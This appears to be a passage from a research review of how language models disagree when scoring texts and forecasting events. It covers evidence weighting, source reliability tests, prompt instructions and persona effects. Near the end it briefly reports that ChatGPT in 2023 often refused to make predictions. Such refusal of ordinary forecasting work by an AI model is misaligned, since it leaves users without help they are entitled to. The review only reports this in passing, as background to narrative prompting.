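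The models' justifications varied even when their scores agreed. The researchers compared the justifications by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and has a maximum of 1. For sentiment, the scores had a correlation of 0.85, but the justifications had an average similarity of 0.69. Across all measures, average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. Boustanifar and Mansouri take this as evidence that models can reach similar scores by different interpretations. But a justification of one or two sentences can include only a few details from a 3,900-word text, so two models that interpreted a call the same way could still quote different cheerful remarks. It's hard to say whether 0.69 is low without a comparison between two runs of one model.

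When the justifications were more alike, the scores were closer together. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation in disagreement. But even a statistical model that also included the company's size, the style of the text, the industry, the quarter and the type of measure explained only about 20% of the variation in disagreement.

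### Consequences for research and markets

Researchers usually score texts to study something else. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether each model's scores were related to the company's stock return on the day of the call and the next day, after adjusting for market movements. Higher sentiment went with higher returns with every model's scores, but the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation of sentiment. For climate risk, the estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 points, and only the estimate from Qwen's scores was statistically significant.

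For several measures the estimates had different signs, but no measure had both a significantly positive and a significantly negative estimate. The results therefore don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that three people using three different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure. The researchers also ran 89 of these regressions, enough for a few to look significant by chance.

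*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares models' labels with human ones. The researchers used 18 models to label texts for 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. Labels from the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. In 68% of cases where a real difference existed, the researchers could find a combination of model and prompt that gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

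The models' disagreement about earnings calls could be useful if it showed which calls were ambiguous, in which case analysts and investors should disagree about the same calls. Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the models' disagreement over all thirteen measures and compared it with five later outcomes: the spread of analysts' next forecasts, the error in those forecasts, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, trading volume and the variability of returns. They found no significant relationship with any of them and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the models, not the text. That is plausible, but the average also includes the word-count errors and the differences on "respect" and "teamwork", which could hide a link between these outcomes and disagreement on a more relevant measure.

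In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six models how news headlines about American companies would affect their share prices, a task close to forecasting. When the models' disagreement was one standard deviation higher, abnormal trading volume was 4.6% higher the next day. The disagreement may itself cause some of this trading, since investors who consult different chatbots could end up trading with one another. Consistent with this, the link between disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages.

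### Newer models

The main comparison used seven low-cost models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Boustanifar and Mansouri chose them because scoring thousands of long texts is expensive and most research of this kind uses similar models. They then used two models from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rescore a random sample of 250 calls on three of the measures.

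| Measure | Correlation between the older OpenAI and Google models | Correlation between the newer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Counting improved the most. The newer models' word totals were between 50% and 100% of the true number, and their counts of specific items correlated at 0.75. Both models' ratios also moved closer to those from a conventional program that applies the counting rule directly, so the models were probably becoming more accurate as well as more alike.

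The gain in agreement was small for clarity. OpenAI's and Google's models had agreed better than the average pair from the start, so the newer results may overstate how well other developers' models now agree. The researchers didn't rescore integrity or political risk, and it's unclear whether the Best Buy disagreement has disappeared.

### From scores to forecasts

These results show that models can disagree about a text before they predict anything. If one model rates a company's answers as evasive and another rates them as frank, they start a sales forecast from different assessments. It is harder to infer from the gap in their ratings how far apart their forecasts would be.

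One reason is that most of the measures have no agreed true value. The models' average sentiment score had a correlation of only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words, but neither is the correct answer. A score of 0.6 for integrity has no fixed meaning, so one model may give 0.6 and another 0.3 for the same assessment of a company. Probabilities, however, can be checked against outcomes. If one model gives 60% to a large set of events and another gives 30% to the same events, at least one of them is badly calibrated. Models' forecasts may therefore differ less in their general level than their scores do, especially if the briefing includes a market price for them to follow.

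Boustanifar and Mansouri expect prediction to produce more disagreement than measurement. Prediction does give models more to differ on, including what they learned in training and what they assume about the future. But the study didn't ask for any forecasts, so this is a conjecture. The nearest evidence in its data is that models disagreed more on calls with more forward-looking language, but the effect was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in such language went with an increase of about 0.03 standard deviations in disagreement.

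In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, models also rated one headline differently depending on the time horizon. The headline was about the cinema chain AMC selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. For the next day, four models rated the news as good for the share price, citing benefits such as better liquidity, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it as bad, citing concerns such as lost revenue. For the next month, OpenAI's and Google's models rated it as good, Mistral's switched from good to bad, and the other three gave no direction. Since the headline was the same each time, the changes must come from what each model expected to happen after the sale.

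## Do models give the same evidence different weight?

Two models can interpret a briefing the same way and still make very different forecasts because they weight its facts differently. Suppose the question is whether a bill will become law this year, and 30% of similar bills do. The briefing contains three factors: the president has endorsed the bill, a powerful committee chair opposes it, and polls show voters like it.

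The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

On this scale 50% is 0, and the base rate of 30% is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. Suppose that at full weight the endorsement adds 1.5, the opposition subtracts 1.0 and the polls add 0.8. Model A gives the three drivers weights of 1, 0.3 and 1, while model B gives them 0.3, 1 and 0.5.

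| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Endorsement | 1 × 1.5 = +1.50 | 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.45 |
| Opposition | 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.30 | 1 × (−1.0) = −1.00 |
| Polls | 1 × 0.8 = +0.80 | 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.40 |
| Total | +1.15 | −1.00 |
| Probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) | 76% | 27% |

Both models could truthfully cite all three drivers in their rationales. The 49-point gap comes entirely from how much each driver counted.

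Removing a driver gives a rough measure of its weight. Without the endorsement, model A's forecast would fall from 76% to 41% and model B's from 27% to 19%. The measure is rough because the same evidence moves a forecast less when the forecast is already close to 0% or 100%. An endorsement worth +1.5 in log-odds raises a 50% forecast to 82%, but a 95% forecast only to 99%.

Models can also differ in how strongly they react to evidence in general. A model that halved all three weights would forecast 45%, compared with 61% at full weight. Its forecast would look cautious, as most models' forecasts did compared with market prices in Prophet Arena. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that when models chose between a premium product and an alternative, the variance of their log-odds differed by a factor of about ten from one model to another. This may be the same kind of difference.

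Psychologists have long estimated people's weights with a similar sum, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies to language models:

judgment = β₀ + β₁ × driver₁ + β₂ × driver₂ + …

In a method called policy capturing, researchers vary the drivers over many cases and find the weights (the βs) that best predict a person's judgments. People only partly know their own weights, according to research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). A weakness of the sum is that it treats every driver as separate evidence. If voters like the bill because the president endorsed it, adding both drivers counts some of the same evidence twice.

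### Recognising the better source and following it

A driver may not affect a model's forecast because the model fails to identify it, or because the model identifies it but gives it little weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested these two possibilities separately. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios, each about a fact with two possible values, such as whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In the binder scenario, a trusted record gives the location at 10:00, reports describe what happened afterwards, and the model has to choose which location the evidence better supports at 14:00. The 13 models could answer only with a letter.

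In the main test, two sources disagree. One supports location A and the other location B. Each has made eight earlier reports that someone has since verified. One source was right seven times and the other only four times, which is no better than tossing a coin. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer could not influence the second, they asked which location was better supported. Then they exchanged the two sources' records and asked again. The history-swap effect is the resulting change in the model's choices:

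history-swap effect = P(model chooses B, when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B, when A's source has the better record)

An effect of 100 percentage points means the model always sides with the source with the better record, and an effect of 0 means swapping the records makes no overall difference.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how a careful reasoner should respond. Taken at face value, a source that is right seven times in eight adds ln 7, or about 1.95, to the log-odds of the location it supports, and one that is right half the time adds nothing. If nothing else favoured either location, swapping the two sources' track records would move the probability of B from 12.5% to 87.5%, and a model that picks the likelier location would switch every time. Zhang and colleagues don't mark any choice as correct, since the evidence leaves the dispute open.

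They tested other factors in the same way. To test independence, they varied whether two reports came from separate original observations or the same one. To test event time, they varied whether a report described 12:00, after the trusted record, or 08:00, before it. To test text order, they moved the same block of text to a different place. The table gives results from the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. The second column is a percentage and the others are changes in percentage points. A negative figure for text order means the model favoured whatever came later in the text.

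| Model | Recognises the better source | History swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
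| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All eight models could nearly always tell which source had the better record, but they differed widely in whether they followed that source. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B recognised the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the sources' records apparently never changed its choice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 also responded strongly to source history. GPT-5.4 hardly did, but separate observations moved its choices by 70.2 points. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to both, but more to separate observations.

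These gaps nearly disappear when the answer is clear. Once the researchers added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, all eight models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. Sampling noise can't explain much of the pattern, at least for Qwen. When the researchers reran thousands of identical requests on three Qwen models, only 0.4% to 1.4% of the answers changed.

The test's design explains GPT-6 Sol's low figure of 0.7 for independence better than the idea that the model ignores whether reports are independent. Both sources had the same record, either seven out of eight or four out of eight, and changing it from the worse to the better moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points. Two independent sources that are right only half the time are no more informative than one, and a source that is usually right can be convincing on its own, so independence could make little difference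 in either case. In another test, GPT-6 Sol's choices differed by 42 points between two messengers passing on one observation and two passing on separate observations.

GPT-5.4's pattern is harder to justify. Whether the sources were independent strongly affected its choices, and the effect was only slightly larger when the sources had good records than when they had poor ones. Separate observations therefore seem to have affected its choices even when the observers were right no more often than chance.

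### What a choice can hide

A model can give a driver weight even when changing that driver doesn't change its choices. Suppose models C and D give source history the same weight, adding 1 to the log-odds of B when B's source has the better record and subtracting 1 when it has the worse. The rest of the evidence puts the log-odds at +0.5 for model C and +2 for model D. Swapping the records in B's favour moves C from −0.5 to +1.5, or from 38% to 82%, so it switches from A to B. The same swap moves D from +1 to +3, or from 73% to 95%, so it chooses B both times. Their history-swap effects are 100 and 0, despite their equal weights. Qwen3.8-27B may be like model D, perhaps because it stayed with the trusted 10:00 record whatever the two sources reported.

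The models also ran under different conditions. The Qwen models answered without writing out any reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings. A model asked which source has the better record only has to compare the records, but a model asked where the binder is has to think of comparing them, do it, and apply the result before it starts its answer. Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from how much room each had to reason, and not from a lasting difference in how they weigh evidence.

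Zhang and colleagues partly address this by looking only at scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times. Its history-swap effect in those scenarios was still 0.7 points. But identifying the better source when asked doesn't show that the model compared the sources while choosing. It also understood the records less well than the 99% figure suggests. When the two sources had equally good records, it never recognised this, and in a related test it stated both sources' exact scores correctly only 54.5% of the time.

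### When it happened and where it stands in the text

The event-time test measures whether a model accounts for a report being out of date. The trusted record is from 10:00, so a report about 12:00 may describe a change since then, but a report about 08:00 can't. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on this difference, shifting by 99.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.7's shifted by only 25.3 points.

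The position of a paragraph, however, has no bearing on where the binder is. Qwen3.5-27B still chose a location 43.7 points more often when the text supporting it came last. InternVL3.5-14B, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, favoured the location whose supporting text came first, by 39.4 points, although about 12% of its answers across the whole benchmark were unusable. If both models received the same briefing, the order of its paragraphs alone could lead them to different answers.

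An average can also hide variation in order effects. GPT-5.4's order effect was 13.8 points overall, but it was 1.7 points when the report described 08:00 and 26.0 points when the report described 12:00. Order apparently affected GPT-5.4's answers mainly when the report could have been a real update.

The order of options or arguments affects models' answers less in some tasks than in others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found an average preference of only 2.1 points for the answer option that came first. In 83% of cases, a model gave the same answer in all 33 runs, 12 of which had the options reversed. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 points on yes/no questions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as judges in legal disputes. Eight of them significantly favoured either the party presented first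 or the party presented last. Reversing the order also changed some rulings in no consistent direction, which looks more like instability than a preference for either position.

The order in which a model reads material can affect how sure it is, even when its choice stays the same. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. When a model chose correctly in both orders, its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning often still depended on which version came first. This effect could shift a probability forecast, but a test that records only choices would miss it.

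### Changing the weights

Zhang and colleagues next tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence by inserting extra text just before the final question. None of the text added new evidence. One version, the control, was irrelevant padding. Another restated the relevant facts in prose, including each source's record, and a third set out the same facts in a structured record, organised by source. The last version added a rule to the structured record. Under this rule, the model was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events. It was not to count copies of one observation as separate support, or decide by the order of the text alone.

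The table shows the effects across all 500 scenarios, in percentage points. For text order, it gives only the size of the effect, not its direction.

| Inserted text | History swap: Qwen3.5-9B | History swap: Qwen3.5-27B | History swap: Qwen3.6-27B | Text order: Qwen3.5-9B | Text order: Qwen3.5-27B | Text order: Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
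| Padding | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating facts already in the scenario made the two larger models respond to source history. Organising the facts into a structured record produced no significant further gain, but the rule added 39.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 for Qwen3.6-27B. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models were 100% accurate under every condition.

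The weights therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a user can change them without supplying any new information. Even padding cut Qwen3.5-27B's order effect by more than half and doubled Qwen3.5-9B's. A measured weight describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt, so two models that seem to weigh sources differently might be much closer under other instructions.

But the weights can't be adjusted freely either. Nothing in the experiment made Qwen3.5-9B respond to source history, although the rule did make it respond more to independent observations. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule strengthened the effect of source history and weakened the effect of event time by 11.8 points. Qwen3.8-27B was not part of this experiment. In an earlier test, adding each source's exact number of correct reports to the prompt raised the history-swap effect to more than 20 points in Qwen3.5-27B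 and Qwen3.6-27B, but the effect stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

The rule explicitly mentions source reliability, so the gain may only show that the models follow instructions. The researchers tested the rule only in combination with the structured record, so it is unknown whether it would work as well alone. All three models also came from one family.

Telling a model what to consider doesn't always bring the weight it gives each factor closer to what was intended. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and estimated how much weight each gave to 87 attributes, such as correctness and empathy. Giving Qwen3.5-4B a list of six attributes to consider raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the match between its weights and the target weights fell slightly, from 59% to 54%.

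### From invented scenarios to probabilities

The binder scenarios are very different from real forecasting. Each has only two possible answers, and a real briefing seldom includes a source's score on its last eight reports. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 80 scenarios in more natural language and got broadly similar results, but those scenarios are invented too. Most importantly, the models made choices and did not give probabilities for real events.

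Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used probabilities to measure how much weight models give to evidence, though for everyday scenes. Each item has a situation, a statement that might be true of it, one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang asked 15 model set-ups for the statement's probability without either sentence and, in separate conversations, with one of them added.

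The same sentences changed some models' forecasts much more than others'. Across the set-ups, the average shift in the expected direction ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points. Some models also responded more evenly to supporting and contrary sentences than others did. Supporting sentences raised the probabilities given by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by nearly the same amount (25.9 and 25.4 points), but contrary sentences lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 24.7 points and Claude's by only 18.6.

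Jhang then presented the same information as hearsay, replacing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". The average movement became significantly smaller in 13 of the 15 set-ups, but models differed in which evidence they discounted. OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, moved much less on supporting evidence when it was hearsay (4.7 points, down from 14.4) but just as much on contrary evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted contrary hearsay, moving 16.5 points instead of 24.7. Jhang noticed this contrast only after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

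Hearsay also made OLMo-2 move in the wrong direction more often, in 22% of cases instead of 16%. Giving all hearsay the same reduced weight would shrink the model's movements without reversing them, so another factor must also be involved.

Some of these differences may come from the models' starting points. About 42% of OLMo-2's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. A model that starts at 100% can't go any higher, however much weight it gives to the new sentence. Both models also moved less when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. OLMo-2's average movement fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 25.3 to 22.8. The study can't show which model's weights were right, because the items specify only the direction in which a sentence should move the probability.

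A single piece of evidence can change a model's forecast on a real question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), removing one news article moved the forecast by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. An article's source may matter much less, at least to small models. Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that identical articles moved forecasts equally far whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news made some forecasts worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest developments.

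None of these experiments compares how much weight several leading models give the same facts in a real forecast. That would require giving every model the same briefing, with and without one factor that drives the outcome, and repeating each version often enough to separate the effect of removing that factor from sampling noise.

### Where different weights could come from

Developers train a model in stages, and the weight it gives to different kinds of evidence could form at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, a model trained on more court judgments may pick up different habits for handling conflicting evidence than one trained on more investment advice. Later training uses example answers, human ratings or tasks with checkable results to teach the model to answer requests, and could strengthen some of those habits. Larger models may also be better at combining several factors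 at once. These explanations are all plausible, but very little evidence distinguishes between them.

The closest thing to a direct test measured cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, rather than the weighing of evidence as such. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of example requests and answers, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining were more alike in their biases than models trained on the same collection, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the examples.

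The effect was weak, however. On the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate and has a maximum of 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by examples and 0.014 for random groups. OLMo-7B and T5-11B also differ in size and architecture, so the effect can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone.

Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the examples could change the models. This is less of a worry because they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that had been fully trained on examples. But all of these models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment didn't vary reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

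Models released by the same company can weigh the same factors very differently. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence and barely to source history, and GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in the same tests. *JudgeProfile* found that Google's Gemma 3 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness when grading answers, while Gemma 4 put following instructions ahead of correctness. Developers can change a model's data, training methods and size at once, so these comparisons can't show which change was responsible.

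Size is slightly easier to study because Alibaba releases Qwen models of several sizes in each generation. In the order test, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 favoured what came first by 20.8 points, while the 27-billion version favoured what came last by 43.7. Only the larger one began to follow source history after the researchers restated it. But the order effects of the 27-billion versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 range from 8.2 to 43.7 points, so size can't be the whole explanation.

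Larger models may follow the rules of probability more closely when they update. Jhang cites a 2025 study by Imran and colleagues of five families of pretrained models. In that study, consistency with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, rose with model size (a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). If that continued in the largest models, they should give the same evidence more similar weight. The commercial models in the binder scenarios show little sign of this, since their history-swap effects ranged from 6 to 100 points.

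Chance during training may also affect how a model weighs evidence. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, some biases were close to zero in one version and much stronger in another. Two models could therefore weigh the same evidence somewhat differently even if their developers had used the same data and methods.

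## How much do the instructions in the prompt change the forecast?

People who want a better forecast from a language model often begin by telling it to act as an expert, start from how often similar events happen, argue both sides or reason step by step. These general instructions leave the model to decide which kinds of evidence to consider. In the binder scenarios, a rule about weighing sources changed some models' choices a lot, but that rule listed the kinds of evidence to consider.

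Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompt instructions with a control prompt that asked only for a probability. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench once under each prompt, at temperature zero. The questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of the year or whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The prompts contained no news articles.

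For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the Brier score under the control from the score under the instruction. In their main analysis, 35 of the 37 instructions made no significant difference. Their estimated effects ranged from an improvement of 0.014 to a loss of 0.011, and the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The other two instructions made the forecasts less accurate. Instructing the model to begin with a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule for each new piece of information raised the Brier score by 0.030. Instructing it to propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best raised the score by 0.033.

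The biggest improvement came from asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. In a simpler analysis, this prompt did significantly better than the control, as did prompts to start from the base rate and to state a general principle first. But that analysis ignores that the same questions and models recur throughout the data, and its estimates were about 0.005 more favourable for nearly every prompt. There is therefore some evidence that base-rate prompts help, but it is weak.

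In a second study, the researchers gave the same 100 questions to six models, adding OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before they answer. They tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more successful instructions from the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools, and others came from earlier research on forecasting. None was significantly better than the control in the main analysis. One was significantly worse, by 0.023, and superforecasters had written it. (The simpler analysis also put it last, but not significantly so after correction for the number of prompts.)

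This odds-ratio prompt has the model restate the question as a claim about the future and give the odds that it is true. The model then thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each one is true, and settles on a final forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues don't explain why it failed, but the prompt doesn't have the model estimate how likely each related statement is to be true. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a related statement also has a 10% chance of being true. The event's chance is 55% if the statement is true and 5% if it isn't, which is consistent because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. A model that averages the 10% and the 55% will answer about 33%. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages over all prompts were between 41.5% and 44.8%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

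### Newer models

These models are old now, and newer ones might follow a forecasting method better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. Without web access, the models read the plans that economists register before an experiment, then forecast its results, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. The full sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and Astra's contains 862 questions from the 21 papers released after its training cutoff.

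Vivalt tried two alternatives to the original prompt. In the first, Vivalt told the model to consider the relevant literature as a structured reference class, which is a more elaborate way of starting from base rates. In the second, Vivalt told it to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved accuracy across the models.

Results can also change when the instructions don't. When Vivalt sent every model the original prompt a second time, the average squared error rose by 10% for GPT-5.1 and fell by 8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. A few papers with very large errors strongly influence these averages. If a researcher changes a prompt's wording and sees an improvement like Fable 5's, the same improvement might have occurred without the change.

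### The same score from different forecasts

A prompt can change a model's forecasts considerably while hardly changing its average accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two events, and a new instruction moves the forecasts to 60% and 40%. If both events happen, the average Brier score changes from 0.25 to (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26.

In general, if p is the old forecast, d the movement and o the outcome (1 or 0):

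change in Brier score = average of d² − average of 2d(o − p)

The second term is positive when forecasts tend to move towards the outcomes and negative when they tend to move away. If an instruction moves forecasts in directions unrelated to the outcomes, that term is close to zero, and movements of 10 points worsen the score by only 0.1², or 0.01. The estimates in the first study by Schoenegger and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.0055, so an instruction could have moved every forecast by 10 points in a random direction without showing a significant effect.

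Their results include several signs that forecasts did move. For the control and eight of the instructions, the table shows the average forecast, the average distance of forecasts from 50%, the estimated change in the Brier score, and the standard deviation of that change across individual forecasts.

| Instruction | Average forecast | Distance from 50% | Change in Brier score | Standard deviation of the change |
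|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 | 0.106 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 | 0.128 |
| List pros and cons | 44.8% | 15.2 points | −0.009 | 0.111 |
| Act as a superforecaster | 45.3% | 17.1 points | −0.001 | 0.114 |
| Break the question into parts and estimate each | 45.6% | 17.2 points | +0.008 | 0.153 |
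| Write a debate between two people | 46.0% | 13.9 points | +0.009 | 0.135 |
| Propose five answers and select one | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.033 | 0.153 |
| Update by Bayes' rule | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 | 0.172 |

The superforecaster role didn't change the average forecast or the accuracy. But forecasts were typically almost four points further from 50% than under the control, and the scores of individual forecasts changed with a standard deviation of 0.114. Moving a forecast from 50% by about 11 points changes its score by that much. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the researchers didn't run the control twice, so we can't tell how much.

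The small gains from base rates may come simply from lower forecasts. The instructions with the best scores tended to lower the forecasts, and those with the worst scores tended to raise them. If most of the 100 questions resolved "no", a prompt that took a few points off every forecast would improve the score even if the model judged individual events no better. In the second study, the average forecast was 38.4% under a prompt that combined base rates with the 100-cases question, nearly 12 points below the average under the odds-ratio prompt.

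### Playing a role

Some instructions barely change the forecasts. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o adopt 2,368 personas, one at a time, from short biographies, mostly of economists and similar experts. In each role, the model answered 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. It forecast euro-area inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment, using the bank's latest press release and recent economic data.

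For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation across roles was 0.03 percentage points in a typical round, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. The model gave its answers to one decimal place, so a standard deviation of 0.03 would result if nine roles in ten gave the same number and the tenth differed by 0.1. The model ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this variation could be due to chance. The average error with roles differed by 0.01 percentage points from that of 100 runs without a biography, which was not significant.

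The way Iadisernia and Camassa chose the biographies limits what we can conclude from this result. They kept only neutral descriptions of people with expertise in monetary policy and a connection to Europe, and removed anyone described as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about" something. The remaining roles contained little that would change the model's forecast. GPT-4o may also have learned the published results of most of these surveys in training, which would keep its forecasts similar whatever the role.

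Roles with opinions or detailed backgrounds may matter more. Iadisernia and Camassa cite a 2024 study by Zarifhonarvar in which roles with political leanings produced partisan differences in expected inflation, much like those in surveys of people. They also cite a 2025 study of the equivalent American survey, in which Hansen and colleagues based the roles on the real participants' education and employers. The forecasts were less accurate when a generic forecaster replaced these roles.

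### Clarifying the question or changing it

Telling a model to answer as a partisan changes the question to what a partisan would expect, so the forecast should change too. Other instructions only clarify what the user already wanted to know. In the XRP example, asking for the median price instead of "what will it be worth?" would have made the four forecasts easier to compare, even if some of them had changed a lot.

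One way to tell whether an instruction changes the question is to ask whether it would change the answer of a forecaster who already understood the question perfectly and had considered everything relevant. A clarifying instruction wouldn't. An instruction to start from base rates or reason step by step shouldn't either, because it concerns only the method. If an instruction about method changes a model's forecast, the forecast depended on how the model went about the task.

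By this test, some of the prompts in the first study by Schoenegger and colleagues change the question, probably by accident. One offers the model a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The tip falls by $2 for each percentage point closer to 50%, where it reaches zero. If the offer is taken literally, a model whose honest forecast is 70% would earn $40 for giving it and $100 for answering 100%. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 16.0 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Another prompt explains the Brier score, which does reward honest probabilities, and forecasts under it were on average 14.8 points from 50%.

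A third prompt has the model imagine that "it's one year from now" and explain why the event did or didn't happen. Many of the questions covered a single week in December, so a model that followed the instruction closely would explain events over the wrong period.

Two models that would make the same forecast under a plain prompt will make different ones if an instruction changes how only one of them interprets the question. Prophet Arena, by contrast, reworded its prompts without altering the task, and the models' scores barely changed.

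### Stories set in the future

The best-known attempt to improve forecasts by changing the task was narrative prompting, which asks the model for a story in which the outcome is already known. It dates from 2023, when ChatGPT often refused to make predictions. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 about 2022, both directly and through fiction. In one prompt, Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 that goes through the past year's inflation and unemployment month by month. Two research assistants together ran each prompt 100 times.

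In GPT-4's stories, Will Smith won the Oscar for Best Actor every time and Jessica Chastain won Best Actress 42% of the time, but the stories failed to predict Best Picture. Asking GPT-4 directly produced much worse predictions, sometimes worse than guessing. When GPT-4 wrote a speech for Powell, the inflation figures in it were on average close to what American consumers had expected at the time, but further from actual inflation. Pham and Cunningham concluded that storytelling helped the model combine what it knew.

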